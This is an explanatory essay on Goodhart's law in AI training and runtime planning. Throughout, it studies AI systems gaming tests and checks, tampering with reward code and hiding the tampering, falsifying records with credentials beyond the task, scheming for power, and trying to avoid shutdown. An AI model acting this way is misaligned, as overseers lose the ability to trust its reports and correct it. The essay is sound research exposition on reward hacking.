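# Training-time selection and runtime optimization in Goodhart arguments about AI

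## What are the two kinds of optimization, and where does each one act?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking its purpose once someone optimizes it strongly. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

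The law matters for artificial intelligence because developers can rarely measure the thing they want. They train and test their systems on a proxy instead, a measurable stand-in such as a test score or a reward function. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), writes the true objective as r* and the proxy as r̃, and defines the gap between them as

$$\Delta(x,y)=r^{\star}(x,y)-\tilde r(x,y)$$

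where x is the situation and y is what the system does in it. An exploit is a behaviour that scores high on the proxy and low on the true objective, so its gap is strongly negative. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who copies someone else's homework because good homework brings a reward.

Training-time selection acts on the system's parameters, choosing them by the results they produced on the proxy. Runtime optimization occurs if the trained system also searches or plans while it runs, in situations that did not occur in training. The two processes can find different exploits, so a Goodhart argument about one does not automatically hold for the other.

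### Training and planning as formulas

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system through trial and reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents it as a loop. An agent observes the state of its environment, its policy picks an action, the environment responds, and a reward function turns the result into a number. The policy is a mapping from situations to actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose parameters (adjustable numbers, often billions of them) determine the mapping. A learning algorithm changes these parameters on a slower time scale. After the agent has acted many times, the algorithm shifts them so that better-rewarded behaviour becomes more probable.

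Let D be the collection of training situations, and let R(s, π_θ) be the proxy reward that a policy with parameters θ earns on average when it starts from situation s. Training looks for

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[R(s,\pi_\theta)\right]$$

Here E stands for an average over training situations, and arg max for the value of θ that makes this average largest. No real training run finds that value. The usual algorithms repeatedly estimate which small change to the parameters would raise the average and then make that change. At best, they settle at a local optimum.

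A planner works on one situation at a time. It takes a set of possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, and passes the predictions to a scorer, a function that ranks them. If P(s, a) is the predicted result of action a, U is the scorer, and A(s) is the set of actions that the planner compares, it picks

$$a^{*}(s)=\arg\max_{a\in A(s)}\;U\big(P(s,a)\big)$$

and no parameters change. For machines that act step by step, Murphy gives a longer version. The planner scores whole sequences of actions up to some horizon, adds an estimate of how good the final state would be, carries out only the first action, observes what happened, and plans again. A crude way to do the search is to draw sequences at random and keep the best. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, study a more refined relative, in which a simulated robot's planner draws 256 plans at every step and weights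 them by a score learned from human preferences.

Training averages over s, so situations outside D don't affect the result. For the planner, s is the situation the system faces now, which may be one that no developer foresaw. Training uses rewards that some behaviour has already earned, whereas a planner of this kind relies on predictions, so any error in the predictions or the scorer directly affects its choice. Planning is also slow, but according to Murphy, its advantage is that the choice fits the current state and does not depend on how well a previously learned policy generalizes.

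### A coding agent with two exploits

Coding agents are a convenient example because their reward is simple. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a software repository. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team turns public projects into training tasks. They take a change that a project has accepted, separate the fix from the tests that came with it, and restore the code to its broken state. The agent receives a description of the problem and tries to fix it. A script then runs the tests, and the reward is whether they pass. The team checks that the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) points out that passing still only approximates the real objective, a correct fix.

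Suppose the agent can edit the test file. Exploit A is to rewrite the failing test so that it passes whatever the code does. If the agent tries this in a training episode and the script reports a pass, the training loop strengthens the behaviour just as it would an honest repair. Gui lists modifying or deleting tests among the known hacks of such environments, along with special-casing the test inputs and exiting early with a success status. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on the model of that name, also warns that training can reinforce reward hacking and raise scores without improving the work.

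An automated review of the Qwen Team's training attempts found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of them and tampering with the surrounding evaluation machinery in 8.25%. These attempts passed 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with 60% for all attempts, in an environment that the team had already hardened. This is weak evidence that tampering did not increase the reward there, because the model may tamper mostly on hard tasks that it would have failed anyway. Whether tampering increased the reward matters because training strengthens a behaviour for the reward it brings, regardless of how often the behaviour occurs. The running example assumes that Exploit A did increase the reward.

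Now a company deploys the trained agent on its own systems. A server there records which test runs passed, and the agent has credentials that let it edit those records. Exploit B is to change "failed" to "passed" on the server. No training environment had such a server, so the average in the first formula has no term for Exploit B, and no reward ever strengthened or discouraged it.

A planner could still choose to alter the record if three conditions hold. Writing to the record has to be among the actions the planner compares, the planner has to predict correctly that the record will then show a pass, and the scorer has to rate a recorded pass highly. If the scorer rated working software instead, altering the record would gain nothing, and a real repair would score higher.

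An agent could also use Exploit B without planning to. Learning Exploit A may have given it a broader habit of making checks pass, and that habit might extend to a server it has never seen. A single case of Exploit B in deployment would therefore not show that the agent had planned it.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four variants by the mechanism that breaks the relationship between the measure, M, and the goal, G. These variants often occur together.

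- **Regressional.** The measure is the goal plus noise, M = G + noise, so picking a high M also picks lucky noise. If goal and noise are independent, both follow a bell curve around zero and both have the same spread, a candidate that measures 4 is really worth 2 on average. Choosing by M still helps here, but the result disappoints, and no inexact measure escapes the effect.
- **Extremal.** Selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low beyond the speeds it was built for, for example.
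- **Causal.** Someone intervenes on the system, and the intervention itself breaks the link. A teacher who alters the grades raises the measure and leaves the learning where it was.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with goals of its own, takes advantage of the measure. The standard story, possibly a legend, is of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

Exploits A and B both resemble the teacher who alters the grades, because the agent sets the measure directly and leaves the software broken. From the developers' side, they also resemble the cobra story, since the developers created the incentive and the agent acted on it. Either way, both exploits are classified the same, because the classification describes how a proxy fails and not whether training could have affected the failure.

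How bad the failure gets depends on how strong the optimization is and how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the tails of the distributions of the true goal and the proxy's errors, that is, how common extreme values of each are. If extreme goal values are more common than extreme errors, strong optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the benefit shrinks to zero, and eventually more optimization lowers the expected value of the goal. In principle, this applies to both training loops and planners.

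One simple way to measure the strength of optimization is to count candidates, so that picking the best of 2ⁿ random samples amounts to n bits. Manheim (2019), in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, doubts that this describes most real optimizers. A long search may only mean that the problem is difficult or the search inefficient. A better warning sign seems to be a proxy value that is unusually extreme compared with the rest of the search space.

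### Three things called "the proxy"

In discussions of Goodhart's law in AI, "proxy" refers to at least three objects, which are easy to confuse.

The training loop computes the training reward, R in the first formula, and uses it to change parameters. In deployment, often nothing computes it. If the developers replaced every test the day after training ended, the coding agent would behave as before.

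By contrast, a scorer that designers give to a runtime planner is U in the second formula. The system consults it at every decision, so replacing it changes behaviour at once. For example, developers might have the coding agent write ten patches and let a learned scorer choose among them. The scorer may come from the same data as the training reward, or even be the same function. But its mistakes now matter in whatever situations the system meets, and the developers didn't know what those situations would be when they collected their data.

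A trained policy's learned objective is whatever its own planning aims at. Nobody writes this objective down, and it exists only if training has produced a policy that plans internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a policy a mesa-optimizer. The training reward does not determine what the learned objective will be. If the coding agent's training environment blocked all tampering, a policy that plans for working code and a policy that plans for a recorded pass could earn the same reward on every training task. On the company's server, where tampering is possible, only the second policy would have a reason to change the record.

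An older vocabulary from *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) helps to keep these apart. It divides specifications into ideal (what the designers wish for), design (the objective they state) and revealed (the objective an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour). The training reward and a hand-picked scorer are both design specifications. A learned objective shows up, if anywhere, in the revealed specification. The match is loose, because an observer can infer an objective from the behaviour of a system that doesn't represent one. Krakovna and Kumar also note that mesa-optimization can cause trouble even when the developers implemented the ideal objective.

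Some of the strongest arguments depend on which kind of optimization is meant. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that aims to maximize expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe, unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the proxy. A designer can build an agent with that aim by giving the proxy to a planner as its objective. But training a policy on the proxy doesn't guarantee that the policy aims to maximize it, so applying the argument to a trained policy requires separate evidence about the objective it learned.

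### Selection, control and search in a map

The division between training and runtime resembles two earlier distinctions. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argued that the word "optimizer" covers two clusters. A selection process builds candidates over many rounds, getting feedback on each, before it outputs one. Earlier attempts do not change how good a later candidate is, and only the final output counts. A control process gets a single run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to steer, but it flies only one path, every decision affects what is still possible, and full feedback arrives too late to use. Judging how well the missile optimizes requires comparing its path with paths it never took, and there is no single correct way to choose them.

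Training is fairly clearly a form of selection. Manheim notes that gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step, moves through its space a little like a controller, but classifies it as selection in almost all actual uses.

One kind of optimization can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller because every move in a real game counts, but it selects each move by grading many alternatives. According to Demski, the best known way to build very powerful controllers is to put a search inside them. One can judge the program as a selector, by how good its choices look in its own model, or as a controller, by what happens in the game. Selection can also produce a controller, as when engineers train a network to steer a robot. In a trained AI system that plans, a selection process produced the controller, and the controller runs another selection process inside it. Demski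 remained somewhat unsure about the distinction and suggested that it may separate kinds of analysis more than kinds of systems.

In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a related distinction between search in the territory and search in a map. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile, among those that don't outweigh a reference stone. They could compare the rocks on a balance, discarding any that are too heavy and keeping the best so far. This is search in the territory. They could also weigh everything first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers, which is search in a map. A map takes effort to make, but it can be used for many tasks, including ones nobody had in mind when making it. It also adds sources of error, such as a badly calibrated scale. Search in the territory avoids the map's errors but requires handling the actual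 rocks during the search.

Neither distinction matches the one between training-time selection and runtime optimization, which concerns when optimization happens and which situations it can reach. Training can search in the territory, as when a coding agent's tests are actually run, or in a map, as when a robot learns in a physics simulator. Runtime optimization usually searches in a map. But an agent that writes ten patches, runs the tests on each and submits the best is selecting in the territory at runtime, and it can do this without predicting the results or changing its parameters.

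A system can control its environment at runtime without optimizing at runtime. For example, a policy that reacts to each input without comparing options steers its environment much as a thermostat does. Its responses may be as good as those of a search. This is called amortized optimization, in contrast to direct optimization, which searches afresh each time. But any exploit in the policy's behavior must come from what training selected or from how that generalizes to new inputs.

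The boundary between training and runtime can also move, because some developers may keep training a system on data from its deployment. Episodes with the results server then enter D. If the agent alters the record in one of these episodes, for whatever reason, and the altered record brings a reward, the next update can strengthen Exploit B just as earlier updates strengthened Exploit A.

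## Which exploits can the training loop produce, and what limits them?

Developers usually train coding agents with policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of behaviour that scored better than average. The training loop can reinforce an exploit only if the system tries it during training and the proxy rewards it. But training also changes behaviour in situations that don't arise during training, so the trained system may do things that were never reinforced.

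### One update, step by step

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, write out the update for a language model. The loop draws a task s from the training collection D, and the model makes G attempts at it, y₁ to y_G. The loop scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average score and adjusts the parameters. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the update is

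$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s),\qquad A_i=R(s,y_i)-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R(s,y_j)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π makes attempt yᵢ more probable, and η sets the size of the step. The advantage Aᵢ is the attempt's reward minus the group average. If Aᵢ is negative, the parameters move in the opposite direction.

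Suppose the coding agent makes five attempts at a repair. Four fail, and the fifth passes because the agent rewrote the test (Exploit A). With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.2, so the exploit has an advantage of 0.8 and each failure has −0.2. If one of the other four had been an honest repair, the exploit and the repair would each have an advantage of 0.6. If all five attempts pass, every advantage is zero and training does not reinforce the exploit. Training therefore reinforces Exploit A most on tasks that the agent can rarely solve honestly.

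The sum includes only attempts that the model made in situations s from D. It leaves out every other attempt, however much reward that attempt would have earned.

Prakash and Buvanesh trained a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never produced a correct answer, so all rewards were zero, all advantages were therefore zero, and it learned nothing. Three more elaborate training methods designed for scarce rewards also failed. On a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four methods worked. This task was legitimate, but the same arithmetic applies to an exploit that a model never tries.

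### Rare exploits and impossible ones

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out that a language model normally gives every possible output some positive probability, but that very rare outputs are effectively invisible in a finite sample. If an exploit appears in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent episodes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

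If the agent tries an exploit on average once in a million episodes, the chance that it tries the exploit at least once is about 9.5% in 100,000 episodes, 63% in a million and 95% in three million. An exploit can be this rare just because it takes many steps. A sequence of twenty choices, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes a chain of states in which the chance of reaching the goal by random exploration shrinks exponentially with the chain's length. The estimated gradient there is usually zero, as it would be if the policy had nothing left to learn. Exploits may therefore remain undiscovered even after the policy has stopped changing.

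Exploit B needs the company's results server, which no training environment has. Its p is exactly zero, so the formula gives zero however long training runs.

This holds only if the policy cannot reach the situation during training. A policy that acts with some randomness has a non-zero chance of visiting any state reachable from its starting point, as *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) notes. If the training sandbox had an unnoticed network connection to the server, Exploit B would be rare instead of impossible.

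In practice, p also changes during training. Wu and colleagues compared several models before and after reinforcement learning, sampling hundreds or thousands of answers per question. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model never had, but it no longer solved 175 that the base model had. Training could presumably also make an exploit rarer before the loop ever samples it.

### From a first success to a habit

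A single success changes the model's parameters only slightly. To study when an exploit takes over, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes. In most runs, the model was told that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, and it could write that function itself. The average run had about 59,000 attempts, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have about a 6% chance of appearing during the run. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts used the loophole.

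A model that hacked more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. More attempts per problem could make onset earlier, probably because the loop was then more likely to find a rare hack. Starting with the easy problems also led to earlier onset than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems come last, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks, which fits the arithmetic of the five attempts above. They used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to choose four orderings to delay onset. In real training, these delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four baseline orderings, with the same problems and loophole. This supports the view in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on flaws in the reward.

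Training before reinforcement learning also affects whether a model learns to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), large models first trained on data with about 1% cheating examples cheated nearly 100% of the time within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, while base models without those examples did not. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. The examples and the request probably made hacks more common in the first samples, which gave the training loop hacks to reinforce.

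The loop also does not always find the highest-scoring behavior. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simulated agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three artificial needs and earned extra reward for relieving them. Some had a button that reset all the needs at once. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 per episode, and on each of 200 sampled layouts, some route to the goal earned more. Yet only 2 of 80 training runs with the button learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

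The agents with the button still acted almost at random, so they had not mastered an exploit. They collected most of the reward the button could give but never learned the task that offered more reward. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for all 20 runs to succeed. The learning algorithm may have missed the larger reward because it required a long sequence of correct actions, while the button's reward was available immediately.

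### Behaviour in situations that training never visits

Suppose Exploit B never occurs in a training run, and two reward functions disagree about it but agree on every attempt in the run. With the same random draws, the run ends with the same parameters under either function. The reward Exploit B would bring therefore cannot cause training to favour it.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, express a related fact in terms of how often a policy takes each action in each state. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The frequencies are all zero in a state the policy never visits, so what it would do there doesn't affect its expected return.

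But an update that ignores the rewards in a situation can still change behaviour in it. Write the update above as θ ← θ + ηg, where g combines everything the loop learned from the sampled attempts. For a behaviour b in an unvisited situation s′, the change is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(b\mid s')\approx\eta\;g\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(b\mid s')$$

If the policy were a lookup table with separate parameters for each situation, the product on the right would be zero. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so the product usually isn't zero, and reinforcing Exploit A changes the probability of Exploit B. The formula doesn't include the reward for Exploit B, so this effect doesn't depend on it. Exploit B becomes more likely if similar parameter changes increase the probability of both exploits, and less likely if the changes that favor one work against the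 other.

The graph puzzle shows how large such side effects can be. Prakash and Buvanesh trained one model only on graphs with five branches of five nodes. It then solved about 65% of the graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, on which the original model had never earned any reward. Mixing the hard graphs with graphs that had only two branches didn't help, because the model often explored just two branches of the hard ones before answering. Testing whether exploits carry over as this legitimate skill did requires separate experiments.

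### A search that never included the shortcut

The same limit applies when developers select something other than a policy. In a second experiment, Metoyer (2026, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*) searched for good reward functions. Each candidate gave the agent extra reward for four kinds of event: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. Twelve numbers determined how much reward each event gave and how soon it could give reward again. Two search methods tried 120 candidates each. To score a candidate, Metoyer trained new agents with it on two tasks, three times per task, and averaged their success rates over all of training. Including a second round for the finalists, this took 1,560 training runs.

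One of the two selected rewards went on to the final test with the button. Before that, all 20 runs with it succeeded on the key-and-door task, compared with 8 of 20 with the task reward alone. On a task that the search had not used, the average success rate over training was 0.457, compared with 0.004.

Then Metoyer added a free reset button, which had been absent throughout the search, and trained new agents from scratch on the key-and-door task.

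| | Without button | With button |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Button presses, share of steps late in training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

When agents had the button, the selected reward did worse than no extra reward, which had given an average of 0.286, although that comparison used different random seeds. The search could not reject a reward that made the button attractive, because none of its agents had the button.

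However, the button was present when the new agents trained, so ordinary training-time selection could act on it. The experiment therefore doesn't show an exploit that first appeared at runtime. The agents also didn't end up pressing the button constantly. For comparison, a policy choosing at random would have pressed it on 14.3% of steps. The test covered one reward, one task and one learning algorithm, and pressing the button carried no penalty. Metoyer recommends including anticipated exploits in the search but did not try this, so we don't know whether it would have led to a more resistant reward.

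### The same reward with a different outer loop

Which exploits training can reinforce also depends on which rewards count toward each action. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the update for longer tasks in which an action's multiplier is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted. If the discount factor is zero, only the immediate reward counts, so the update doesn't reinforce an action for rewards that come later.

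Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this restriction still holds when the learner is part of a larger training loop. Their agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. They wanted the agent to ignore the next round, so they set the discount factor to zero, and the agent learned to defect as intended.

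They then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the inner learning rule stayed the same, but agents in large populations now often learned to cooperate. An agent that happened to cooperate benefited from its earlier cooperation, so it scored well and the outer loop copied it.

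Cooperation here represents any strategy of changing the environment now for a later gain. In a simulated news service, the same researchers trained a recommender to predict which articles users would click. It could become more accurate by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. The outer loop improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change only above about 60%, so it seems only fairly capable recommenders made users easier to predict. The simulation was designed so that recommendations changed users, so the result concerns the effect of the outer loop and not how much real services influence people.

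The restriction can also be lost without an outer loop. In three of five such runs, a different algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating, apparently because the agent's current action was correlated with its previous one. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited another. This greatly reduced cooperation in the simple game but did not work well for the recommender.

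### Training on data from deployment

The simulated recommender kept learning from users it had already influenced. When developers continue training after deployment, situations that were impossible in the original training can occur, though rarely. Suppose that one in a thousand of the coding agent's deployment episodes involves the results server, and that the agent alters a record in one in a thousand of those. Exploit B now has a probability of one in a million per deployment episode. If the developers train on a million deployment episodes, the chance that it appears at least once is 63%.

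The source of the reward determines whether the loop then strengthens Exploit B. If the reward comes from the altered record, Exploit B gets a positive advantage whenever other attempts at the same task fail. If the developers rerun the tests on a separate machine, the exploit counts as a failure, and the same update makes it less likely. Continued training therefore also gives developers their first chance to discourage such exploits.

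The system may also affect which situations enter its future training data. In the simulated news service, users became less likely to return if the top article did not interest them. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained, so the recommender got almost no further data about the other types.

Even then, no later update could reinforce an exploit that ended the developers' ability to train the system, as a successful takeover would.

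## Do exploits learned in training carry over to new situations?

Exploits learned in training often carry over to similar tasks, and sometimes other kinds of bad behaviour come with them. It is less clear whether training also gives a system a general aim, such as getting a high score, that would lead it to new exploits in unfamiliar situations. We can't tell from training results alone, because quite different policies can get the same reward.

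After learning Exploit A, which is rewriting failing tests, the coding agent may have a habit of editing any test file that blocks it, or it may aim to get a pass recorded. The company's results server has no test file to edit, so only the aim would make the agent more likely to use Exploit B, which is altering the record on that server.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this ambiguity. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent still acts competently in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. The agent then earns little reward, whereas an exploit earns a high reward. Goal misgeneralization can therefore happen even if the reward function is perfect.

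Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

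Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more often. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept heading for the corner until they let the cheese appear in quite a large region around it.

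The agent's training also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the agent had been seeking the positions the critic valued most, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The two networks had therefore learned different proxies for getting the coin, even though they were trained on the same reward.

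Another test separated color from shape. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A different agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

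To separate misplaced goals from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a device d that follows a fixed rule:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior weight of each reward function or device. Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward and a path that the first explanation predicts better. In a small grid world, this method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that headed for the goal's old location, but only 0.07 to a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

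But this calculation uses only the path, not what happens inside the network. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. A policy that moves right and reacts well to obstacles, without planning, would behave just like the CoinRun agent.

### Which motives does selection favour?

If many motives fit the same training behaviour, we would like to know which ones training is likely to produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from "cognitive patterns", the computations inside a system that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns whose actions earned reward. We can therefore assess any motive by how strongly the actions it leads to would cause training to preserve it. The paper uses "motive" loosely, as a way of predicting behaviour. Even a tendency to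 close every bracket counts, so having a motive does not imply planning.

They describe three groups of motives that can all earn the maximum reward:

- **Fitness-seekers** want to be selected, or want something that directly causes selection, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want something that selection makes possible. An agent that wants long-term power, for example, would score well in training so that its developers deploy it.
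- **Kludges** are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing a reward model elsewhere, which together happen to score well.

These groups can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. A schemer would seek power once deployed, while a fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever seems to be rewarded. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that a kludge tuned to training is unlikely to pursue very new strategies competently, whereas a capable reward-seeker would have reason to find creative ones.

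One of Mallen and Shlegeris's examples is close to Exploit B. In it, an AI wants the reward number in a log file to be high. If the AI edits the file while the training loop takes its reward from somewhere else, training does not strengthen this motive. But if the AI's best way to raise the number is to pass the tests, training strengthens the motive along with the test-passing. So a coding agent could come to want a recorded pass because it had no access to the record during training.

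Training may favour general motives because they work in new training environments. If an agent meets a task that none of its narrow motives fits, but knows what would score well, a general motive produces the rewarded actions and training strengthens it. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, and one narrow motive for each would be enough. Narrow rules are also faster to apply, and models' behaviour still depends a lot on the text they were first trained on.

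Mallen and Shlegeris also mention a counting argument for schemers, since a huge number of long-term goals would all lead to scheming. One commenter objected that such arguments are invalid unless they account for which goals neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, because the number of possible goals matters little if training rarely reaches any of them. The order of events in training may matter too. If an agent is penalized for a hack early on, it may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. According to the follow-up, the model omits the AI's own reflection, which might turn out to be the main influence on its motives. The model is more useful for listing candidate motives than for predicting which one an AI will end up with, so much of that prediction has to come from experiments.

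### From one exploit to another

Experiments show fairly consistently that language models that learn one exploit can start using others. EleutherAI's testbed contains 26 kinds of exploit in coding problems, so researchers can train a model on some and test it on the rest. EleutherAI found that after this training, GPT-OSS models used the held-out exploits more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating learned on simple number puzzles carried over to more realistic programming problems.

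In an older experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on increasingly serious exploits, from agreeing with users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. They then tested a bigger jump by giving the model a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward, which had never been possible in training. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of these it also changed the code's tests, which hid the tampering. A comparison model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times.

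The comparison shows that learning the easier exploits made tampering more likely. But an agent with a strong general aim of getting reward, and the ability to edit the code, should have tampered much more often than once in 700 attempts. A weak habit of altering whatever file computes the score fits the result better, although a rare or context-dependent aim could also produce it.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with whatever a scoring rule counts. As a control, they also trained models on ordinary answers to the same requests. The models trained to cheat also cheated in new settings. They preferred less knowledgeable graders, and when asked to write a reward function for themselves, they wrote one that gave the maximum reward. The preference for less knowledgeable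 graders looks more like an aim than a habit, because choosing such a grader earns nothing by itself and only makes a high score easier to get later. However, the models learned by imitating written examples, not by earning reward. They may have learned to play the part of someone who games scores, and the experiment does not show what training on reward would select.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, used only reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding environments with loopholes, many of which a model couldn't exploit with one memorized trick. The models found the hacks without anyone describing them. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success.

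Both models then hacked more in environments they had never seen, sometimes in new ways. In one environment, the task was to obtain more processors than allowed to speed up a calculation. GPT-OSS did the long calculations before the timer started, a hack the researchers hadn't expected. In other environments, some of them similar to those used in training, the models failed to find the loophole. They tended to try the first exploit they thought of and stop.

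Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of hacks and a mild inclination to use them. They argue that a general drive for reward would have raised hacking fairly evenly wherever a score could be gamed. The unevenness is reasonable evidence against a strong drive, but it can also come from limited ability, because a system with a strong drive may still not know where to look for the flaw in the scoring.

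### Misbehaviour that earns no reward

Some models that learn to hack also start behaving badly in ways unrelated to scores. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *School of Reward Hacks*, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model fantasized about dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down, although its training examples were harmless.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar effect with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its earlier training, and then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had actually used. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' values. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it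 tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chats made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

In 2026, three groups tried to reproduce this with models whose weights are public. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny) found at least some of the effect, while Yudelson and Ivanov found almost none.

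| | Golechha and colleagues | Jose and Stastny | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 |
| Source of the hacks | Prompt, invented documents, or both | Prompt | The models' own exploration |
| Compared with | The same training with the hacks disabled | The same training with the loopholes fixed | The models before training |
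| Misalignment after learning to hack | Higher in some models, mostly on two tests | Clearly higher | Close to zero |

The increases that Golechha and colleagues found came largely from a test in which the model works as a trading assistant. It learns that its firm will expand the use of AI if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate a violation. In two runs of the smaller Olmo model, it framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of trials, but the misalignment rates in these runs averaged only 12.8% and 10.0% across all six tests. The comparison model, which had no hacks to learn, also became slightly more misaligned.

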